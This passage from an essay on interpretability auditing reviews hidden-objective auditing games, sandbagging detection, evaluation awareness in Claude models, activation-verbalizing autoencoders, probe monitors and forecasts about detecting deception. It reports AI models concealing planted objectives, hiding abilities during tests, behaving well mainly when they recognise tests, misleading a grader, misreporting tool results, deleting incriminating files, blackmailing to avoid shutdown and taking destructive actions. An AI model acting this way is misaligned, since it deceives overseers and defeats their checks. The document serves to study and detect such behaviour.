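2. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences in its answers while concealing that it was doing so.

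The other five habits tested whether the model was trying to please reward models, since a model that had only picked up the 47 would have no reason to show them. The objective also included concealment, because reward models supposedly gave very low scores to answers that admitted to flaws from training.

Four teams of people investigated the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that several succeeded and that some of those used interpretability tools productively. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tools that helped did so by leading auditors back to the documents that had planted the objective. In later tests with AI auditors, a dictionary was enough to succeed only if it had been trained on those documents, so it may have been little more than a way to search them. This isn't a fatal objection,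 since developers have their own training data, but a fault that arises naturally may not come from any particular document.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay it and reported the results in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time and often fixated on its first hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both important to finding the objective. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop them.

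Black-box methods could have found the objective too. In the original study, auditors could ask the model to continue a text about "the assistant" instead of speaking as the assistant, and 11.4% of the samples mentioned reward-model biases. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, 1.2% did. So the game showed that interpretability could help with an audit, but not that it was necessary.

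Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a version from the open model Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist a wide range of attempts to extract a confession. Both black-box tricks then failed almost completely. They also looked at a dictionary that someone else had trained on the original Llama, and found one entry that was active whenever their model exploited a bias. But that entry mostly responded to chemistry and technology, and they weren't sure that finding it would have led an auditor to the objective.

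*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors looked for models that hid their abilities during tests. The auditors couldn't reliably tell these models from honest ones. Probes for deception gave better evidence than black-box methods did, but harmless quirks that the opposing team had trained into some models set off false alarms.

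### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it was in a test?

The first prominent examination of a commercial model dealt with a problem that nobody had planted. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the model often recognized when it was being tested. Anthropic learned this by reading the model's answers to 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt a model to do something harmful for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model never did so, and in over 80% of the scenarios it said that it seemed to be in a test.

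If the model behaves well because it recognises tests, those results don't show how it will behave in real use. Removing the remarks about tests wouldn't settle the matter, because the model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to determine whether the good behaviour depends on recognising tests by examining the model's internals.

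The team first compared an early version of the model with the final one. It trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and listed the features whose activity on the test scenarios had grown most between the two versions. These included features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. On the honeypots, the team measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the model's own remarks couldn't have activated these features.

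The team then suppressed the representations by steering the model away from them at every token. It tried 14 directions, ten of which were dictionary entries. The other four came from subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" and "The following is a fictional scenario".

| Scenarios | Model said it was in a test | Harmful actions normally | Harmful actions with a direction suppressed |
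| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. Suppressing ten randomly chosen dictionary entries with the same strength produced no harmful actions there, so arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain the effect. The honeypot result is also too large to be luck, since a model that misbehaves 0 times in 100 probably has a true rate below about 3%, and suppressing the strongest direction made it misbehave 8 or 9 times in 100. The sabotage result is much weaker because it rests on one or a few extra cases out of 50.

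Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests. Even with this awareness suppressed, it did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and in some cases it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 after the team suppressed a direction.

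There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. A direction for "this is a test" might also carry something about behaving ethically, although the paired sentences don't mention good or bad behaviour. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual even for models that misbehave. Anthropic also tested, without steering, whether the entries' natural activity in an earlier version of the model predicted which of its 1,000 answers would be harmful. The prediction was only slightly better than chance.

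The result also does not imply that Sonnet 4.5 was plotting, because, as Anthropic points out, recognising a test might simply remind a model of its principles.

Black-box testing had found the awareness and had shown that the model rarely misbehaved when it mentioned a test. A method that uses only the model's output scores found more. It takes the difference between the logits of the new model and those of an older one and exaggerates it:

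$$\text{amplified} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a word whose logit had risen from 1 to 2 gets a logit of 3. The amplified model mentioned tests more often, and earlier in its answers. Neither method could remove the model's awareness of being tested to see what happened. In the scenario with the deleted files, the normal model had refused without mentioning a test, so its answer gave no hint that its behaviour might depend on one.

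### Turning an activation into a paragraph

The Sonnet 4.5 team had to guess which concepts were relevant before suppressing them. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, give auditors text to read before they make any guess. The method uses three copies of the same language model. The target copy never changes, and the other two learn to translate its activations into English and back.

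1. The target reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's numbers with the recorded activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
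3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and outputs a list of numbers, its guess at the activation.
4. The researchers compare the guess with the original and update both copies to reduce the error.

For an activation $h$ and a description $z$, the error is the squared distance between them:

$$\text{error} = \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't, because it produces words, and there is no way to change a word by a tiny amount and see whether the error shrinks. It learns by reinforcement instead, with the negative of the error as its reward. Suppose it writes two descriptions of the same activation. "A line of verse" leads to an error of 0.5, and "a line of verse that will rhyme with rabbit" leads to 0.3. Training makes descriptions like the second more likely.

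This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and they penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. They tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

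The researchers also checked whether the descriptions correspond to anything the target model uses. In one experiment, the system prompt gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rule that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. It then gave odd numbers much more often. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it presumably changed something upstream of the answer. The setting is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

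### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Black-box testing had found the behaviour but not its cause. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as "really" a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka, but this began before that word, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian answer.

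This led the team to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched for such examples and found them. This is probably the clearest case so far in which a developer learned something it needed to know by examining the inside of a frontier model. The team could fix the data, and the discovery doesn't depend on trusting the descriptions, because anyone can read the faulty examples. The descriptions made the cause much easier to guess, though a clever engineer might have guessed it from the answers alone.

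In another case, automated testing had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its own tools. When a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The output alone couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it misreported the result, which the researchers took to mean that it had registered the conflict but hadn't planned to mislead. An attribution graph also showed that the earlier answer influenced the report more than the tool's result did.

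Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros in a program, but it used one and set a variable whose name indicated that it hadn't. Anyone who read the program closely would have caught the false statement. Descriptions of the model's internals added a motive, because they referred to a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it. The model's written reasoning mentioned neither a grader nor an attempt to mislead one.

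### Awareness that the model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to look for signs that the model recognized tests without saying so. They picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's answers, generated a description for each token, and had another model judge whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

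Opus 4.6 showed signs of awareness that it was being tested in 16% of the transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for measuring ability, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

An answer counts as aware if any one of 50 descriptions refers to a test. This can easily produce false alarms, so the comparison with ordinary use is essential. If each description had even a 0.5% chance of a false reference, about 22% of answers would be flagged by accident. In 50 ordinary coding sessions, two answers (4%) were flagged, and both were about designing tests. Ten of the 16 tests scored above 5%, and in seven of those the model had said nothing about being tested.

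Nobody can check these figures directly because there is no independent record of what the model recognised. The researchers instead checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being in a test moved the measure in the expected direction. Rewriting test questions to sound like real requests lowered it or left it unchanged in all 11 tests they tried.

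The measure can also miss awareness. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, the measure detected less awareness than black-box methods based on the model's own words, because it sampled only 50 tokens of a very long answer.

A simpler black-box alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this might work, but they prefer their method because a question prompts the model to reconsider the whole conversation, and because a deceptive model might lie. The second reason is stronger, but only if the verbalizer's output would be more truthful than a deceptive model's own answer.

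### Back to the planted objective

To compare the method with others, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went back to the 2025 model with the planted objective, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained the verbalizer on generic text that didn't include the invented Oxford paper. With the verbalizer's descriptions, the auditor found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs, even without access to the training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition.

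The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study directly. The verbalizer started as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already contained information about the study. The same would be true in a real audit, so the test is still fair, but the verbalizer is therefore partly a way to elicit what a model has learned.

Plain search worked better than the new method when the auditor had the right data. An auditor that could search only the pretraining documents often found the Oxford paper almost immediately, and the descriptions mainly distracted it. Auditors with all the training data did worse because they expected problems to come from the later stages of training and concentrated on those.

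A 13% success rate is useful for finding problems but nearly useless for ruling them out. If one model in ten had such an objective, a run that found nothing would lower the chance that the audited model had one only from 10% to about 8.8%, even if the method never gave false alarms. Layer depth also matters, since verbalizers trained on a later layer described individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the objective behind them.

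*AuditBench* reports more mixed results for this family of tools. Its best white-box tool was the activation oracle, a model trained to answer a researcher's questions about an activation. On one model that argued against AI regulation, the oracle raised the auditor's success rate from 0% to 88%. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool often produced the right evidence without helping the auditor, who might use it only five or ten times, follow a false lead, or mistake the right clue for ordinary behaviour.

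### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. One included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Another, about a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Most of these errors are close to the subject, and the descriptions get broad themes right more often than names or quotations. Statements that recur across neighbouring tokens are also more reliable. The error rate stayed roughly flat during training, so more training seems unlikely to fix the problem.

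An auditor can catch a false claim about a text by reading the text, but can't check a claim about what the model was planning in the same way. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can also draw inferences that go beyond the activation. This is a disadvantage compared with a probe, which is too simple to make things up in that way. Anthropic reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

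They also take a lot of compute. Each description has up to 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript could mean generating up to 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts and for monitoring a model throughout its training.

### A lighter tool

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic used to find the workspace in Claude, also translates activations into words but needs far less calculation. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers average these tables over many token positions to get one fixed matrix for each layer. Multiplying an activation by that matrix leads to a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say.

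The original lens gives every position equal weight, though some contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort the activations into clusters, compute a separate average for each, and learn how much weight each cluster should get. In practice, this mostly discards the bad clusters. Their version, the J++ lens, is still one matrix per layer, so it can directly replace the original.

A matrix is much less able to produce a made-up explanation than a verbalizer, but a list of words is harder to interpret than a sentence. In the question about the animal that spins webs, any reader could have guessed that the missing step was "spider". The lens is more useful when a model's written reasoning omits a step that nobody would guess, though an auditor would still need to confirm that step by changing the activation.

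### Probes as monitors

Audits examine a sample of a model's behaviour before release, while a monitor has to check every conversation afterwards. Probes suit monitoring because they add little compute to each conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, describes how researchers turned probes from a diagnostic tool into safety monitors, which often detect a problem earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. Newer probes go beyond a single weighted sum. Some use attention to pick out the important tokens, and others keep a running average that favours recent ones.

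*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) has one of the clearer comparisons between probes and black-box monitors. The researchers trained simple probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. On realistic data of kinds the probes hadn't seen, their average AUROC was above 0.91. Medium-sized language models that read the same conversations did about as well, but the probes took far less compute.

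The researchers recommend using a probe as a first filter and sending what it flags to a stronger monitor. Suppose 1% of conversations are high-stakes and the probe's scores follow the bell-curve model used earlier to compare probes and dictionary entries. With an AUROC of 0.91, a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary conversations would catch about 73% of the high-stakes ones. The stronger monitor would read only 11% of the traffic, but the other 27% of high-stakes conversations would never reach it. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but send more traffic to the stronger monitor.

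Anthropic also runs monitors in production that rely on translating activations into text. Lindsey wrote in December 2026, when setting out the interpretability team's new priorities, that the monitors weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### What system cards now take from the inside

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic has relied on white-box evidence mostly for claims about what a model recognises, and on behavioural tests for claims about what it does. Tests of Claude Mythos 5 showed that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Based on its interpretability analyses, Anthropic also reported that the model was aware that these actions broke the rules as it took them. This affects the choice of remedy, because teaching a model the rules won't help much if it already knows them. Anthropic also noted that the model's written reasoning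 was denser and harder to interpret than before, which makes a purely black-box assessment less dependable.

In the automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator model with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

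cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. That is a fair complaint. If awareness made the model write a more careful report, it would matter much less than if it stopped the model from cheating.

A black-box experiment gave a rough estimate for a sister model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The model took the shortcut 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment covers one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The experiment also measures the effect of telling a model it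 is being tested, which may differ from the effect of the model suspecting this on its own. But it took only a couple of days and required no access to activations. By reading the model's programs, peralice also found that the model had misreported the numbers it used.

Audits of every kind have worked best on models that don't hide their behavior. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company by deleting data or breaking code, and a blind audit caught all three without flagging either of two harmless models. None of the three had learned to conceal its sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

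## Forecasts due in 2027 and 2028

The most prominent forecast still open is that audits like those of 2025 and 2026, which found some real faults, will soon find most of them. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Unlike most forecasts in this field, this one has a date, but the rest of its wording is less precise.

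Amodei called reliable detection a goal and gave no odds. He did bet that a more ambitious tool, an "MRI for AI" that could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models, would arrive within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Since he expected reliable diagnosis to take at least five years, he was presumably not confident of reliable detection in under three, so the goal is probably better read as a deadline than as a prediction.

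He set the deadline because he thought that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable for people to have no idea how it worked. A year later, in the May 2026 version of its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) called it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

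In the strictest sense, "by 2027" means before 1 January 2027, less than four weeks away. Reading it as "by the end of 2027" is more generous and gives a fairer test.

### What "reliably" would take

A detector is reliable if it rarely misses a problem and rarely raises a false alarm. Nobody can measure its miss rate on unknown problems, so the evidence has to come mainly from problems planted on purpose.

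Suppose that researchers plant 30 problems, one in each of 30 models, and that auditors using interpretability tools find them all. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{30}$. It falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

At 95% confidence, a tool with a perfect score on 30 problems could still have a miss rate of nearly 10%. One miss would raise that upper limit to about 15%.

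| Planted problems, all found | Highest miss rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The top row is the result of Anthropic's blind audit of its three saboteur models, which on its own rules out very little.

The formula also assumes that the planted problems are independent, but the 56 models in *AuditBench* share 14 hidden behaviours. If an auditor found the fault in all 56, the formula would put the limit on the miss rate at about 5%, or about 19% if each behaviour counted only once. The test also needs clean models, because a tool that flags every model never misses anything. By the same arithmetic, it would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%.

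Even a perfect score on 300 planted problems would be weak evidence about performance on natural ones if the two kinds differ, and Anthropic has some evidence that they do. Lindsey mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents of this kind and reported that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." Anthropic also couldn't identify a single root cause.

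Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour. One is a capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the player looks for a hidden piece of text. The task is misconfigured so that the permitted targets contain no solution, and a model that keeps going has to break the rules. This should help to catch a repeat, but it's a black-box test for a known problem, and it doesn't help estimate how many other kinds of problem the audits miss.

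Three planted problems were caught and one natural problem was missed. That is far too little data to estimate a rate, but it's what one would expect if planted problems are easier to find.

### Most of which problems

Checking whether an audit found "most" of a model's problems requires knowing how many there are, and nobody has a complete list. A developer could estimate the share by publishing its audit findings before release, collecting the problems that come to light over the following year, and counting how many were on the original list. The count would still miss problems that never came to light.

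Ecologists' method for estimating how many fish are in a lake could be adapted to estimate the total number of problems more quickly. One team would use interpretability tools to look for problems, and another would use only black-box methods. Suppose the interpretability team finds 12 problems, the black-box team finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The interpretability team has then found 60% of the black-box team's problems. If the lists are independent, it has also found about 60% of all the problems, so the total is about 20. On those invented numbers, the forecast would be narrowly right. But the lists wouldn't be independent, because a well-hidden problem would probably escape both teams. The true total would therefore be higher and the interpretability team's share lower.

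A count also gives every problem equal weight. If a model had 19 minor bad habits and a secret plan to sabotage its developer, a tool that found all the habits but not the plan would have detected 95% of the problems.

Amodei's list of what a "brain scan" should find gives some idea of what he meant by "problems". It includes tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, flaws that make jailbreaks possible, and the cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole. A fair test would need a planted version of each item, and it would be reasonable to score the items separately, since a tool that is good at finding one might be useless for another.

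The goal also requires detecting problems. Finding the cause of Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers was valuable, and arguably it's what a doctor uses an MRI for, but it wasn't detection, since black-box testing had already noticed the answers. Finding the same model's unspoken awareness of being tested is a better example. There are few cases like that so far, and controlled tests of white-box auditing have mostly produced success rates below one half. On the evidence of late 2026, the goal is far from being met, though it remains unresolved until its date passes.

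### Nanda's counter-forecast

In May 2025, the month after Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda published the opposing forecast in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*.

Nanda's forecast is about deception, where the model works against the auditor, while Amodei's is about most problems of any kind. Both could come true if a tool found flattery, faulty training data and test awareness but missed a model that was concealing its aims. The forecasts conflict if "most problems" has to include deception, and Amodei put lying and deceiving first on his list.

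Amodei and Nanda also start from much the same worry. Amodei argued that a model's outward behaviour is poor evidence about deceit, because deceit is what the auditor is looking for, and compared relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He took this as a reason to look inside the model. Nanda doubts that looking inside avoids the problem reliably enough, and hopes only that it will help alongside other safety methods.

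The evidence since then leans toward Nanda's view. Auditors at the UK AI Security Institute couldn't reliably identify models that were hiding their abilities. An AI auditor that could read activations as text, but had no access to the training data, found a concealed objective in only about one run in eight. Nanda gave no date, so his forecast will stay unresolved unless a reliable detector refutes it. If Anthropic misses its 2027 goal, that would support his forecast but not prove it.

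### Where Anthropic stood in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, twenty months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its aims. Lindsey wrote that the team had historically tried mainly to understand neural networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it had moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, meaning by June 2028 at the latest. It was also studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

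Part of the explanation is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get. But several of Lindsey's reasons are about demand:

- Black-box monitoring may be getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
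- Developers have more incidents to investigate, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation drove its decision.
- Developers want to anticipate how their training will shape a model's behaviour in future.

Lindsey's judgement that Anthropic's activation monitors can't yet be a primary line of defence has some support from outside the company. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day before Lindsey's update, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their "efficacy and limits" as "poorly understood", and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

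The change of priorities counts somewhat against the MRI. Amodei had described the ideal as a tool that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and one of the teams best placed to build it has stopped making that its main work. The change doesn't count against the 2027 goal in the same way, because the team's daily work is now much closer to detecting problems. But the monitors fell short with at most 13 months to go, which does count against that goal.

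Amodei hasn't dropped the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He treats interpretability as one safeguard among several, which is close to Nanda's view.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on more than audits to argue that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in its models. Its alignment assessment, which includes interpretability, supports only the weaker claim that such misalignment is "unlikely". The remaining support comes from experience with earlier models, deliberately bad training runs, and an analysis of how the company trained the models. Anthropic also warns that misalignment which appears only in certain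 situations may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

### A goal that came due in October 2026

Anthropic made one dated forecast about interpretability in 2026 that has already come due. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company's archive of completed, changed or withdrawn goals, includes a goal that it set in February for 1 October. Part of the goal was to use interpretability in its alignment assessments in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had moderate confidence in the parts that involved interpretability and high confidence in the rest.

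Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. In its update, it called interpretability an important part of its alignment assessments and noted that all its recent system cards contain evidence from it. This shows that the company uses the methods, but not how much they add. The system cards themselves provide a better argument that it met the target, such as the finding that Claude Mythos 5 was aware of breaking the rules while it did so. The forecast was therefore correct on a loose reading, but a strict reading isn't possible because Anthropic never defined "meaningful signal".

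Another goal in the same roadmap was much easier to judge. Anthropic wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its biological-weapons safeguards that did at least as well as its bug bounty participants. It compared the two on 8 questions for each of 3 classifier generations. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, nearly three months before the deadline. Interpretability could have a similar test, in which auditors look for the same problems with and without white-box tools and Anthropic announces the target score beforehand.

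Anthropic admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. Such tests would show whether detection is reliable. When it set its 2027 goal, it also warned that applying interpretability to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. A scan finished after release could still lead to a fix, but users would already have access to the model.

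### The case for full understanding

In December 2025, Leo Gao, the first author of the OpenAI study that trained a dictionary on GPT-4, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He was giving his own opinion, not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

Gao compared the alternatives to two ways of fixing a program. A programmer can add print statements, run the program many times and guess at the fault from a few clues, or open a debugger, see the program's state directly and often discover several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that future AI will probably look very different from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working. Many practical methods, he said, will certainly break at some point, and their users are hoping that they last long enough.

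He didn't think the field needed a watertight definition of "full understanding" to measure its progress, and he proposed two kinds of test. The test for features puts activations predicted from written explanations into the running model and checks whether it still performs well. This is the test that would show how much of a model Goodfire's neuron descriptions capture.

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a circuit by replacing a component's activation with one from another input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. For example, if an explanation claims that a head in GPT-2 small registers only the position of the repeated name, the head's activation from any other sentence with a repeated name in the same position should work just as well. If the model performs worse after the swap, the head was doing something else too.

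Gao wrote that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. His GPT-4 dictionary preserved 10% of effective compute, but on a weaker test, because the substituted activations didn't come from written explanations.

### Training models to have fewer connections

His main evidence of progress was OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers. These are models in which training holds most of the weights at zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. If a neuron could read from 1,000 inputs and 99% of its weights are zero, a researcher has ten connections to follow instead of 1,000. (The figures are invented.)

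Gao compared the circuits in these models with the 2022 circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John. The 2022 circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. The sparse models' circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons, more than 200 times fewer. A person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

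The test of the sparse circuits was also somewhat stricter. In 2022 the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences, which kept whatever those sentences had in common, such as two people being present and one giving something away. Gao's team used averages over the whole range of text the model was trained on, so the circuit had to supply that information itself.

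The two studies aren't directly comparable, as Gao acknowledged, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 study used an existing model. He guessed that the techniques would extend to existing models. He also conceded that randomly chosen neurons and connections in the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, and that the approach can't scale to frontier models. He hoped the next step would be an interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018, which would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. What researchers learn from small models might then let them develop more efficient methods for larger ones.

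In the strongest recent case for fully understanding neural networks, Gao wrote that it might not be possible at all, but that the potential benefit justified trying. Gao did not forecast that it would soon work on frontier models.

### Whether a person could ever hold it all

One reply to Gao's essay extends the incompressibility argument from describing a model to being certain about it. No one can hold in mind all the detail that a model absorbs from the world. Even if a person only had to answer one question about the model at a time and could look up what's relevant, to be certain of the answer they would still have to check the whole model for hidden structure that invalidates it.

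A defender could settle for answers that are much more robust than other methods can give. The reply's writer used to be more optimistic about this goal but had come to think that it was hard in practice too. One obstacle is self-repair, as in the 2022 study, where other heads took over when the ones that copy "Mary" were disabled. The writer also asked why anyone would still call this weaker goal ambitious, but liked most of the research and wanted it to continue.

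The argument is convincing about proofs but less convincing about robustness, which comes in degrees. An auditor who could rule out 99% of hidden structure would be far better off than one who could rule out none.

Another commenter still saw a reason to pursue full understanding, which might let developers correct a fault at its source. Practical methods tend to find a warning signal and then optimise against it, and the model may learn to hide the signal instead of fixing the fault. But the commenter thought "promising" here should mean that the work could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. Ten years from that discussion is 2035, the latest date in Amodei's range for the MRI.

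### Two markets on full understanding

A prediction market that came out of one of Gao's discussion threads has a much closer deadline. Participants bet on whether anyone will fully understand a model before 2028. Work done by AI assistants counts, and one participant expected nearly every way of reaching a Yes to depend heavily on AI help. If AI took over the world first and solved interpretability afterwards, the market's creator would probably cancel the bets or resolve the market No.

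The market's creator wanted the price to show whether people believe in the research programme. Another participant objected that the price measures this poorly. They doubted that a fully understandable model would exist by 2028, but thought the concepts developed along the way would still be useful, for example in testing the assumptions about activations that sparse autoencoders rely on. The objection is fair, but the creator was also right that a market needs a clear line.

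A Yes looks very unlikely. *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, still described models with fewer than 1,500 parameters as uninterpreted. GPT-2 small is about 78,000 times larger, and the August 2026 study of a one-layer language model left millions of weights that nobody could simplify. A sudden improvement in AI researchers could change the odds, but they would have only 13 months to do the work.

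Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* fails as a market because its resolution criteria are unclear. The title is phrased as a question about a percentage, but the rules don't allow a partial answer. The market resolves Yes once the research community broadly agrees that GPT-2 is solved, and until then it stays open indefinitely, so it can never resolve No. The rules also define "solved" first as sufficiently understanding the majority of the model's computations, and then as fully understanding its operations.

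In April 2026 the price was 33%, set by eight traders who had bet a total of 425 units of play money. They may have thought GPT-2 was a third solved, but they could equally have been certain of an eventual Yes and unwilling to wait for it. Someone who discounts future winnings at 5% a year would pay 33% for a sure payout 23 years away. A trader who thinks GPT-2 will never be solved has no reason to bet, because the market never pays out on No.

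A forecast that could be tested, and that sceptics could bet against, might read: "By the end of 2027, researchers will replace every activation in GPT-2 small with a prediction from a written explanation, and the model will keep half of its effective compute."
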